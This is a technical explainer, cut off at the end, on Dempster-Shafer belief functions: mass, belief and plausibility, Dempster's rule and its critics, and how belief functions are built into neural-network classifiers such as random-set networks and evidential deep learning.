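Philippe Smets then developed his own version, the transferable belief model. Thierry Denœux brought belief functions into machine learning, and his work included an early neural network based on them. But Burger (2018), in *Bridging belief function theory to modern machine learning*, found that very few such methods had spread beyond specialists. Fabio Cuzzolin, who organized the 2014 panel that prompted Burger's paper, has since worked on deep networks that output belief functions.

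### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of possible answers a non-negative weight. The weights sum to one, and the empty set gets zero. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a dog (a), a wolf (b) or a cat (c), and the evidence gives

m({a}) = 0.5, m({a, b}) = 0.4, m({c}) = 0.1.

The weight of 0.4 supports "dog or wolf" without favouring either. Denœux (2017), in *Introduction to belief functions*, points out that a plain set of candidate answers cannot express doubt, and adding weights makes this possible.

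*Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, by Shafer, explains what the numbers in a belief function mean by comparing evidence to a randomly coded message. Someone who knows the truth picks a code at random and uses it to send a true message. The receiver knows the probability of each code but not which one was used, so they try decoding the message with all of them. For example, the message might read "dog" under a code with probability 0.5, "dog or wolf" under one with probability 0.4, and "cat" under one with probability 0.1.

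Suppose a witness who is reliable 90% of the time reports that a tree fell on a car. A belief function assigns a mass of 0.9 to "it fell" and the other 0.1 to "it fell or it did not", because the witness may happen to be right even when unreliable.

Belief and plausibility are sums of masses:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A).

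| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (dog) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| b (wolf) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c (cat) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The belief in dog is 0.5 because that much mass supports dog alone. The plausibility of dog is 0.9 because a further 0.4 is compatible with dog. Belief and plausibility are equal for cat, so all the ignorance in this example concerns dog and wolf.

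A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The credal set of a belief function contains all distributions with P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every set A. Here it is the line segment from (0.9, 0, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with the probabilities given in the order dog, wolf, cat. Credal sets are more general than belief functions, because some do not correspond to any mass function. The philosopher Isaac Levi uses them directly to represent a person who is undecided between several distributions.

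The pignistic probability, which Smets proposed for making decisions, divides each set's mass equally among its members:

BetP(x) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of members of A. Dog gets 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7. This division brings back the dependence on how someone lists the options. If the list had two species of wolf instead of one, the 0.4 would split three ways and dog would get only 0.63. Shafer rejects the step, because he thinks nobody should pretend to have knowledge merely to make a decision look tidier.

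### Combining two sources by hand

Dempster's rule combines mass functions from independent sources. It multiplies the masses of every pair of sets and gives the product to their intersection, that is, to the answers they share. Some pairs share no answer. The rule discards their products, whose total K is the conflict, and divides the rest by 1 − K so that it sums to one:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all B and C whose intersection is A] / (1 − K).

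Suppose a forest ranger who is reliable 60% of the time says that the animal in the photograph is not a dog. Her report puts a mass of 0.6 on {b, c} and 0.4 on {a, b, c}. The products are:

| Photograph | Ranger: {b, c}, 0.6 | Ranger: {a, b, c}, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, 0.5 | no shared answer, 0.30 | {a}, 0.20 |
| {a, b}, 0.4 | {b}, 0.24 | {a, b}, 0.16 |
| {c}, 0.1 | {c}, 0.06 | {c}, 0.04 |

K is 0.30, so each remaining product is divided by 0.70. The combined masses are 0.29 on {a}, 0.34 on {b}, 0.23 on {a, b} and 0.14 on {c}. The bounds are now 0.29 to 0.51 for dog and 0.34 to 0.57 for wolf, which makes wolf the best-supported answer even though neither source had singled it out.

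Shafer derives the rule from the coded messages. If two senders pick their codes independently, the chance of each pair of codes is the product of the two codes' chances. Both messages are true, so the senders can't have used a pair of codes that makes the messages contradict each other. Removing the impossible pairs and rescaling the chances of the rest is ordinary conditioning.

The derivation fails if the sources are not independent. If two independent witnesses, each 90% reliable, report the same event, the belief in that event should be 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. But if the second witness only repeats the first, the belief should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. George Hooper, an English bishop, published both calculations in 1699.

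The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory at least provides the machinery for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer relies on intuition. Shafer replies that Bayesian conditioning needs a similar judgement, and illustrates this with a puzzle. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob or Carl, will be executed, each with a probability of 1/3. Art persuades the guard to name one of the other two who will be released. If the guard names Carl and Art simply removes Carl from the list, Art's probability of execution rises to 1/2. The same would happen if the guard named Bob, so Art seems to be in more danger whichever name he hears.

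Art's mistake is to ignore how the guard chose the name. If the guard picks at random when both of the others will be released, the correct answer is still 1/3, but Art may have no evidence about how the guard chooses. The puzzle shows that a Bayesian can't avoid such judgements either, though it doesn't give users of Dempster's rule a test for independence.

### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, described two doctors who disagree about a patient. The first gives a mass of 0.99 to disease a and 0.01 to disease b. The second gives 0.99 to disease c and 0.01 to b. Only b gets mass from both, and the product of its two masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is 0.9999, and dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives 1. Dempster's rule therefore makes b certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative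 beliefs* (2009) stresses that the result doesn't depend on the particular masses. Masses of 0.6 and 0.4 would also make b certain.

One defence is that the result follows from the zeros. The first doctor gave c zero mass and so ruled it out, and the second ruled out a. If both are fully reliable, only b is left. A Bayesian who treated the two opinions as independent likelihoods would multiply them and reach the same certainty. *DSmT*, a paper in favour of a rival theory, objects that one published defence, by Haenni, changes the example by letting the patient have several diseases at once, but the argument from the zeros does not depend on that change.

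Real doctors are not fully reliable, and Shafer's 1976 book already had a method for combining unreliable sources, called discounting. It multiplies a source's masses by the source's reliability and moves the remainder to the set of all answers. Treating each doctor as 99% reliable is enough to remove the absurd result. After combination, a and c each get 0.490, b gets 0.015, and 0.005 stays on the set of all answers.

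*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounting as a general solution, partly because two equally reliable sources can still conflict, and because no theory determines beforehand when to trust the rule's output. The second objection applies even in Zadeh's case, where the result depends on differences in the doctors' reliability too small for anyone to measure. If the doubt about each doctor is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the three diseases end up almost equal, at 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33.

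Other researchers changed the rule. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several alternatives on a version of the example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. For Zadeh's original masses, their formulas give:

| Rule | What happens to the conflicting mass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded, and the rest rescaled | b: 1 |
| Smets | Stays on the empty set | b: 0.0001; empty set: 0.9999 |
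| Yager | Moves to the set of all answers | b: 0.0001; {a, b, c}: 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | Each product moves to the union of the two sets | {a, c}: 0.9801; {a, b} and {b, c}: 0.0099 each; b: 0.0001 |

Smets's rule treats the conflict as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the list. Shafer can get the same effect without a new rule by adding "some other disease" as an answer that neither doctor has ruled out. Smets's rule also lowers belief when sources agree, an objection Kłopotek (2017) raises in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*. If two experts each give a statement 0.7 and its denial 0.3, Smets's rule lowers belief in the statement to 0.49, while Dempster's rule raises it to 0.84.

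Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule give sensibly cautious results in Zadeh's example. With three or more sources, however, their results can depend on the order of combination, which doesn't affect Dempster's rule. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) uses Zadeh's example to argue for another rule. Because the example has no known right answer, it can expose a strange result but can't establish which rule makes fewer errors in practice.

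Large conflict is still a useful warning that a source may be unreliable or that the list of possible answers may be incomplete. Shafer agrees but adds that how much conflict is too much depends on how much evidence has been combined, because conflict normally builds up as more is added.

### The argument with Bayesians

A Bayesian can also distinguish the fair coin from the untossed one by using a second-order distribution, in this case a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. For the fair coin it lies entirely at 0.5, and for the untossed coin it might be flat from 0 to 1. After eight heads in ten tosses, the flat distribution gives a probability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75 for heads on the next toss, while the distribution at 0.5 still gives 0.5.

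The reply is that a flat distribution is itself a strong assumption. It implies, for instance, that the coin's chance of heads has a probability of exactly 0.2 of lying between 0.4 and 0.6. The result also depends on which quantity is given the flat distribution. Someone who knows nothing about the chance of heads also knows nothing about the chance of two heads in a row, but a flat distribution over the chance of two heads gives the first toss a 2/3 probability of heads rather than 1/2.

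Data reduce the difference between the two starting points, which give 0.75 and 0.77 after the same ten tosses. Complete ignorance can prevent learning. If a credal set contains every possible distribution over the bias, including those that put all their probability on one value, conditioning each of them on the tosses never narrows the bounds. Bayesians can therefore represent ignorance, but their choice of prior remains a problem when data are scarce.

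A second Bayesian argument is about betting. Bruno de Finetti asked people to name, for each event, one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If someone's prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose trades that guarantee that person a loss. For example, someone who prices both heads and tails at zero must give away both tickets and then pay 1 whichever way the coin lands.

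Shafer asks why anyone should have to name a single price. In the photograph example, a person could buy a ticket on dog for up to 0.5, sell one for 0.9 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. An opponent can't force a loss, because each of these trades is fair or favourable under every distribution in the credal set. The betting argument therefore supports single probabilities only for people who must trade at one price. Peter Walley built a theory on separate buying and selling prices. Shafer doesn't interpret belief functions this way, because betting rates don't show what evidence they are based on.

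Bayesians have a stronger case on the link between belief values and observed frequencies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out that a belief of 0.5 in "dog" is the probability that the evidence proves "dog", but people want the probability that the animal is a dog. Shafer replies that the second probability may not exist, because there may be no suitable group of past cases to take it from. He considers belief functions most useful for unexpected evidence and for questions where nobody has collected frequencies. His reply is weak for a classifier used on data like its training data, because the labelled examples supply the frequencies. It is stronger for an input unlike any of those examples.

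*What Does a Belief Function Believe In?* (Matuszewski and Kłopotek, 2018) shows how the link with frequencies can fail. Suppose someone correctly labels 100 photographs, 50 as "dog", 40 as "dog or wolf" and 10 as "cat", so that the shares match the masses in the example. Suppose 30 of the 40 animals labelled "dog or wolf" are wolves. If all the wolves are removed, 60 of the remaining 70 animals are dogs, or 86%. But combining the masses with the information "not a wolf" by Dempster's rule moves the 0.4 on "dog or wolf" to "dog", so the belief in dog becomes 0.9. This is the share we would get by counting the 30 wolves as dogs instead of removing them. Conditioning every distribution in the credal set gives bounds of 0.83 and 0.9 on the probability of dog, and the true share lies between them.

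Matuszewski and Kłopotek's remedy is to have the masses describe the results of imperfect tests instead of the true classes. "Dog or wolf" then means that the animal passed both the dog test and the wolf test. Anyone can check such masses by counting test results, but they no longer measure how many animals are dogs.

Building belief values from confidence intervals also connects them to frequencies. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of heads is about 0.504 to 0.696. Assigning a mass of 0.504 to heads, 0.304 to tails and 0.192 to the pair {heads, tails} gives heads a belief of 0.504 and a plausibility of 0.696. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the true chance of heads lies between the belief and the plausibility about 95% of the time. With 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the mass on the pair shrinks to 0.019.

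Belief functions with this kind of guarantee are called calibrated. They answer the objection for a single source, but combining them with Dempster's rule can lose the guarantee. If a second set of 100 tosses of the same coin also gives 60 heads, combining the two mass functions gives bounds of 0.65 and 0.70 for heads, which exclude the 60% seen in both samples. Under Shafer's conditions, the two can't be combined this way, because both describe the chance process that determines the outcome, and one toss can't have its outcome determined twice. A user can get bounds with a frequency guarantee by pooling the tosses first and building one belief function from all 200.

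### The number of subsets

A set of n classes has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one. A probability distribution over three classes needs two free numbers, since the third follows from the other two, while a mass function needs six. With ten classes there are 1,024 subsets, and Dempster's rule may have to multiply about a million pairs of masses. With 100 classes there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, too many for any computer to store.

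Most practical methods therefore put mass on only a few sets. If they use only the single classes and the full list, 1,000 classes need 1,001 masses, and Dempster's rule never produces any other set. But such a mass function can't represent "dog or wolf", so it can't show which classes the evidence fails to separate. Methods that also put mass on groups from a hierarchy of classes can show some of this. In 1985 Jean Gordon and Ted Shortliffe published an approximate version of Dempster's rule for evidence about groups arranged in a tree, and Shafer and Roger Logan then found an efficient exact one. If every group in the tree divides into at least two smaller ones, n classes need at most 2n − 1 sets.

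Random sampling avoids listing the subsets. A program draws one set from each source according to its masses, keeps the intersection if it is not empty, and repeats. The more the sources conflict, the more draws the program needs, because it discards every draw with an empty intersection. It keeps 70% of its draws in the photograph example but only one in 10,000 in Zadeh's. Shafer found in his own examples that conflict grew with the size of the problem and became the limiting factor.

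## Neural networks that output belief functions

A belief-function network assigns masses to sets of classes instead of a probability to each class. Its designer has to choose which sets can receive mass, because there are far too many to use them all, and has to find a way to make the network put mass on sets of several classes. The second task is harder because training labels name single classes. A photograph is labelled "dog", never "dog or wolf", so the data contain no examples of ignorance about the class.

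### Evidence that fades with distance

In the evidential neural network that Denœux published in 2000, ignorance comes from distance. The network stores prototypes, which are typical examples of the classes, and training moves them and adjusts their other parameters to reduce prediction errors. In the simplest case each prototype stands for one class. If an input lies at distance d from a prototype, that class gets a mass of

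s = α · exp(−γ²d²),

and the remaining 1 − s goes to the set of all classes. Here α is the mass at distance zero, and γ sets how quickly the evidence fades. Dempster's rule then combines the mass functions from all the prototypes.

Suppose a network has one prototype for dogs and one for cats. For a given photograph, the dog prototype assigns a mass of 0.8 to dog, the cat prototype assigns 0.3 to cat, and each assigns the rest to {dog, cat}. Multiplying the masses gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for dog, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for cat, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for {dog, cat} and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for conflict. Dividing these first three masses by 0.76 removes the conflict and gives 0.74, 0.08 and 0.18. A bird far from both prototypes might get only 0.01 from each, which leaves 98% of the mass on {dog, cat}.

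Distances between raw photographs reveal little about how similar their content is, so in 2021 Zheng Tong, Philippe Xu and Denœux applied this kind of layer to the features of a convolutional network. Their classifier can also output a set of classes instead of a single one. Like SNGP and DDU, it depends on the earlier layers to map unfamiliar inputs to features far from those of familiar ones.

Denœux, in *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets*, extends the method to predicting numbers. Each prototype k makes its own prediction μₖ(x), a linear function of the input, and has a precision hₖ. If sₖ is the closeness of the input to prototype k, the combined precision and prediction are

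h(x) = Σₖ sₖhₖ and μ(x) = Σₖ sₖhₖμₖ(x) / h(x).

A third output estimates the variance of the noise. Two prototypes, each with a precision of 10, that predict 3 and 5 with closeness 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined prediction of 3.4 with a precision of 10. If both closeness values were ten times smaller and the two predictions stayed the same, the combined prediction would still be 3.4, but its precision would be 1. For inputs far from every prototype, the precision approaches zero, which represents complete ignorance.

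This network needs a new loss function. Rewarding only belief in the observed value would push the precision towards infinity, and rewarding only plausibility would push the precision to zero. Denœux uses a weighted sum of the two, and in the experiments belief has a weight of 0.9. The amount of ignorance therefore depends partly on a weight chosen in advance.

In a test on 300 simulated points spread evenly over the input range, the noise grew steadily from one end to the other. The learned precision first rose and then fell as the errors grew. Some fall is justified because noisy data leave more doubt about the underlying curve, but Denœux attributes the fall to how the loss responds to large errors. An output meant to measure lack of knowledge therefore also reacts to noise. The network was among the most accurate of nine methods on seven of ten real data sets, which ranged from 308 to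 8,192 examples. That comparison tested the predicted values but not the precision.

### Mass functions inside ordinary classifiers

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, shows that the usual output layer of a classifier already performs the arithmetic of Dempster's rule. The link is Shafer's weight of evidence, w = −ln(1 − s), where s is the mass on a class. If two independent sources support the same class with masses s₁ and s₂, the mass left uncommitted is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), so the two weights add.

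The last layer of a network also adds up contributions. With two classes, feature j contributes

wⱼ = βⱼφⱼ + αⱼ,

where φⱼ is the feature's value, βⱼ its learned coefficient and αⱼ its share of the layer's constant term. Denœux treats a positive contribution as evidence for class 1 and a negative one as evidence for class 2. Let w⁺ be the total of the positive contributions and w⁻ the total size of the negative ones. Dempster's rule then makes the plausibility of class 1 proportional to exp(−w⁻) and that of class 2 proportional to exp(−w⁺). Rescaling them to sum to one gives class 1 a probability of

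1 / (1 + exp(−(w⁺ − w⁻))),

which is exactly the output of a logistic layer, the two-class form of softmax. The result also holds for softmax with more classes.

This probability depends only on the difference between w⁺ and w⁻, while the masses depend on both values. If both are zero, all the mass is on the pair of classes. If both are 5, each class has a mass of 0.498 and the pair has only 0.003. The output probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the masses distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

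Denœux applied this to data on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack, using age and LDL cholesterol as features. An age above about 50 or a cholesterol level above about 6.9 counted as evidence for a heart attack. A young man with high cholesterol had conflicting evidence, while a man near both cut-offs had little evidence either way. Choosing the more plausible class for everyone gave an error rate of 31.4%. A cautious rule chose a class only if its belief was at least as high as the other class's plausibility. Of all the men, it left 42.2% unclassified and misclassified 12.0%. These figures imply that choosing the more plausible class was wrong for about 46% of the men the cautious rule left unclassified, which is barely better than guessing. A simple threshold on the output probability might have picked out many of the same men.

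However, training does not determine these masses, because the output probability depends only on the sum of the constants αⱼ. Suppose one feature contributes 2 for some input and another contributes −2. Subtracting 2 from the first constant and adding it to the second makes both contributions zero. The output probability stays the same for every input, but the mass on the pair rises from 0.07 to 1 for this one. Denœux chooses the constants that minimize the squared weights of evidence over the training data, on the principle that a belief function should be no more informative than necessary. This convention is reasonable, but training data cannot confirm it.

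The masses also do not prevent overconfidence far from the training data. In a piecewise linear network, the features grow with distance from the data, which increases the total weight of evidence and shrinks the mass on the pair. With prototypes, the mass on the pair grows with distance instead.

### Random-set networks

Unlike these designs, the network in *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Cuzzolin's group, learns directly from sets of classes. It is trained to predict a belief for each of many sets, such as {dog, wolf}. A random set is a set drawn at random, and a mass function gives the probability of drawing each possible set.

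The method first sets K, the number of groups of classes to keep. A trained network turns each training image into a list of features, and t-SNE, a compression method, reduces the list to three numbers, so every image becomes a point in space. A Gaussian fitted to each class defines an ellipsoid around 95% of its points. The program then ranks groups of classes by their overlap, which is the volume that all their ellipsoids share divided by the total volume they cover. It starts with pairs and stops when larger groups no longer enter the top K. For CIFAR-10, K is 20, out of 1,013 possible groups of two or more classes, and adding the ten single classes gives the network 30 outputs. For ImageNet, K is 3,000, and choosing the groups takes about an hour.

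Each label then becomes a list of beliefs. For a photograph of a dog, the target is 1 for every set in the budget that contains dog and 0 for every other set. The network has a separate output between 0 and 1 for each set, and the loss for an image is the average over all sets A of

−[t_A log b_A + (1 − t_A) log(1 − b_A)],

where t_A is the target and b_A the predicted belief. Two small penalties discourage negative masses and a total mass above one.

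The program recovers each set's mass by subtracting the masses of its smaller subsets from the set's belief. If the beliefs are 0.5 for {dog}, 0 for {wolf} and 0.9 for {dog, wolf}, the mass on the pair is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4. The penalties do not guarantee valid masses, so the program sets any negative masses to zero and assigns any remaining mass to the set of all classes.

The network predicts the class with the highest pignistic probability. Manchingal and colleagues measure uncertainty either by the entropy of the pignistic probabilities or by the width of the credal set, which is the plausibility of the predicted class minus its belief. In the earlier example of the blurred photograph, the width for dog is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

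### What the loss rewards

The loss function used by Manchingal and colleagues does not support their interpretation of a wide credal set as a sign that evidence is lacking or conflicting. The argument that follows is derived from their equations and is not a result they report.

Among images that the network cannot distinguish, let P(A) be the share whose true class is in A. The loss for set A is the log loss of a yes-or-no forecast, and log loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when b_A = P(A). These probabilities add up across classes. If 60% of the images show dogs and 40% show wolves, the best outputs are 0.6 for dog, 0.4 for wolf and 1 for the pair, so the mass on the pair is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.

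The same subtraction gives zero for every larger group. Both penalties are also zero, because no mass is negative and the masses sum to 1. A network that minimizes this loss perfectly is an ordinary probabilistic classifier, and its credal sets have zero width. A network that memorizes the training labels also produces credal sets of zero width, since each label corresponds to a mass of 1 on a single class.

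The widths that real networks produce must therefore come from imperfect fitting. If the outputs are 0.55 for dog, 0.35 for wolf and 0.97 for the pair, the pair gets a mass of 0.07 only because its output exceeds the sum of the other two. Such inconsistencies may well grow on unfamiliar inputs, where training did not constrain the outputs, so the width can still help to detect these inputs. But a different architecture or a longer training run could change the width even if the evidence stayed the same. Manchingal and colleagues note in their appendix that the network learns each set as a separate label, with nothing to indicate that the labels stand for sets.

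### Results on images

Manchingal and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary network, a five-member deep ensemble and three other uncertainty methods. They used the ResNet50 architecture for all of them and trained from scratch for 200 passes through the data, except on ImageNet, where they started from pre-trained weights. To keep the comparison fair, they did not tune each method separately.

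| Measure | Random-set network | Deep ensemble | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.53% | 92.73% | 92.08% |
| ECE on CIFAR-10 | 0.0484 | 0.0482 | 0.0669 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers (SVHN) | 0.9491 | 0.9384 | 0.9311 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes | 0.9739 | 0.9425 | 0.8775 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 79.92% | 78.77% | 78.56% |
| AUROC, ImageNet against ImageNet-O | 0.6038 | 0.5537 | 0.5428 |

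The random-set network did slightly better than the ensemble on most measures and trained in about a quarter of the time. The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 is larger than the variation between repeated runs. But using the same settings for every method can favor some over others. FSVI, a Bayesian method, reached only 80.29% on CIFAR-10, which Manchingal and colleagues call unexpectedly low. They note that its developers had used a smaller network and altered the training images more heavily. The ensemble may also have done better with different settings.

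The AUROC figures come from the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, so they don't test the credal sets. Part of the gain could simply come from training on groups of similar classes, which makes the shared layers learn which classes are easy to confuse. This might improve the probabilities even if nobody computed masses.

The average width was clearly lower on CIFAR-10 images (0.007) than on house numbers (0.260) or scenes (0.587). The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where the average was 0.238 for ordinary test images and 0.272 for ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O is a deliberately hard test, because its photographs belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes but a trained classifier had confidently assigned each of them to one.

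The width on ordinary ImageNet photographs is almost as large as the CIFAR-10 network's width on house numbers. Imperfect fitting could explain this, since the ImageNet network has 4,000 outputs that should be consistent with each other. So could a real lack of knowledge, since the training set has only about 1,200 images per class, compared with 4,000 for CIFAR-10. However, when Manchingal and colleagues replaced ResNet50 with a vision transformer, the average width fell to 0.108 on ImageNet and 0.195 on ImageNet-O, so the width depends heavily on the network as well as the data.

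They also claim resistance to adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy fell to about 60% and stayed there however much the attacker was allowed to change the image, while the accuracy of three other networks fell to almost zero. They explain that the attack follows the gradient of the loss, which is zero for very confident correct predictions, so the attack leaves those images unchanged. This explanation weakens the claim, because an attacker who used the gradients of a different network might still succeed.

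### Credal sets from an ensemble

A credal ensemble forms its credal sets from the differing predictions of separately trained networks. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the credal set contains every weighted average of their predictions, so the probability of "cat" ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. An ordinary ensemble would report only the mean, 0.53. A credal ensemble needs no special loss or budget of sets.

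The interval's width in this case reflects how far the training data and procedure leave the prediction open, which is closer to a lack of knowledge than the inconsistencies inside a random-set network are. But the bounds depend on the number of networks, because adding one can widen the interval but never narrow it. One badly trained network can make the interval too wide to be useful. The true probability can also lie outside the interval, since all the networks may make the same mistake.

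### Yager's rule inside a network

Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, returns to combining separate pieces of evidence. A shared network feeds three output layers, and each of them produces a non-negative amount of evidence eᵢ for every class i. With E for the total evidence and a constant W equal to the number of classes, the masses are

m({i}) = eᵢ / (E + W) and m(all classes) = W / (E + W).

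With ten classes and a total evidence of 90, the set of all classes gets a mass of 0.1. With no evidence, it gets a mass of 1. The design assigns mass only to single classes and the full set, so it can't represent "dog or wolf".

Sulc combines the three layers with Yager's rule, which moves conflicting mass to the set of all classes. The main reason is that Dempster's rule can make training unstable. It divides by one minus the conflict, so when two sources conflict strongly, a tiny change in one can greatly change the result. In Sulc's example, the largest such effect rises from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to about 5,000 at 0.9998, while under Yager's rule it never exceeds 1.

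This danger seems to have been small in the experiments. With a simple guard against division by numbers close to zero, the network with Dempster's rule reached 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.33% for Yager's rule. The average conflict on test images was only 0.022.

Sulc tested what the mass on the full set means by comparing it with disagreement among people. Fifty people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the networks were not given their answers. The average mass on the full set rose from 0.008 for the images with the least disagreement to 0.043 for those with the most. The rank correlation between this mass and disagreement was 0.278. With Dempster's rule it was 0.263, a difference within the margin of error. On 1,514 pairs of sentences with 100 annotators each, the correlation with disagreement was 0.346 for the mass on the full set and 0.390 for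 the entropy of an ordinary softmax output.

Sulc presents these correlations as evidence that the mass represents a lack of evidence, but when people disagree because a photograph is blurred, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Sulc attributes the correlations to ambiguous images making the output layers disagree, but Yager's rule can put mass on the set of all classes even when the layers agree. If two layers both assign a mass of 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog, half of the products pair cat with dog. The rule counts this half as conflict and moves it to the set of all classes. Two sources that both report that a coin is fair would likewise produce a mass of 0.5 on ignorance, although belief functions are meant to keep randomness and ignorance apart.

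Dempster's rule leaves two reports of 0.5 and 0.5 unchanged but turns two reports of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. That gain in confidence would be right for independent sources, but three layers that use the same features are not independent. Sulc also let the network learn how reliable each layer is, but this had almost no effect. When one layer received badly corrupted features, its learned reliability was still 0.99995.

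Yager's rule has no advantage in out-of-distribution detection either. Its AUROC, averaged over seven other data sets, was 0.860, compared with 0.912 for Dempster's rule and 0.954 for a deep ensemble of five networks.

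## Evidential deep learning and what its training loss rewards

Sulc's layers turn evidence into masses with the same formula as evidential deep learning, or EDL. EDL trains one network to output a distribution over the class probabilities, so a single pass gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed it as a replacement for the standard softmax output, and many variants followed. Whether the outputs measure a lack of knowledge depends on which outputs the training loss rewards.

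### Evidence as counts

In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the flat distribution over its bias becomes a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 9 and 3, each one more than the matching count of heads or tails. For K classes, a Dirichlet has a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1).

The Dirichlet distribution's total strength S is the sum of its parameters αₖ, and its mean gives class k a probability of αₖ / S. The distribution gets narrower as S grows.

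An EDL network replaces softmax with a function whose outputs cannot be negative, for example one that sets negative scores to zero. It treats these outputs, e₁ to e_K, as counts of evidence and uses the Dirichlet with parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1, which sum to the total strength S. Subjective logic, a relative of belief-function theory, translates this Dirichlet into the masses that Sulc's layers use: eₖ / S for class k and K / S for the set of all classes, which stands for "don't know". In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network outputs 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others. S is then 50, so the first class has a mass of 0.8 and "don't know" has 0.2.

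The translation also works in reverse, so each of these mass functions corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes the "don't know" mass as belief "assigned to the entire domain". Subjective logic divides this mass among the classes according to base rates to get a single probability for each class. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) calls this step projection. With equal base rates, the first class in the example gets 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82, which is both its pignistic probability and its mean under the Dirichlet, 41/50.

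Unlike the coin's counts, which record actual tosses, a network's evidence values are ordinary outputs that training adjusts until the loss is low.

### The original loss and its results

Sensoy and colleagues take the Brier score and average it over the Dirichlet. With tₖ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p̂ₖ for the mean probability of class k, the loss for one image is

Σₖ (tₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1).

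The first sum is the Brier score of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on the logarithm, but these assigned too much mass to single classes and made training less stable.

The training loss includes a penalty for misleading evidence. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted Dirichlet distribution, with the evidence for the true class removed, and a flat one, so only evidence for the wrong classes increases it. The penalty's weight rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the start could push the evidence to zero for images that the network would later have learned to classify.

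Sensoy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. In another experiment, they trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other five. EDL's predictions on the unfamiliar images had higher entropy than those of dropout, a deep ensemble or several Bayesian networks. On the five familiar classes, EDL was 83% accurate, compared with 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary network labelled it 2 or 5 with high confidence at some angles, while the EDL network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

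These results made EDL attractive because it needs one network and one forward pass, while a typical ensemble needs five of each. However, the main comparison measured the entropy of predictions on unfamiliar images, but not how well that entropy distinguished those images from familiar ones.

### Prior networks, posterior networks and regression

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, are trained partly on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The target for a familiar image of a dog is a Dirichlet with 100 or 1,000 added to the parameter for dog, while the target for an unfamiliar image is a flat Dirichlet.

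Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, explain why the 2018 loss had trouble with ambiguous images. If 60% of a group of similar-looking images show dogs and 40% show wolves, the combined target has one peak near "certainly dog" and another near "certainly wolf". A single Dirichlet must spread out to cover both peaks, which may reduce accuracy. In 2019 Malinin and Gales reversed the direction of the divergence in the loss, so that the best output has a single peak near 60% dog and 40% wolf.

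Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, do not need unfamiliar examples. They estimate how densely the training images of each class fill the space of learned features, and set

eₖ = Nₖ · (density of class k at the input's features),

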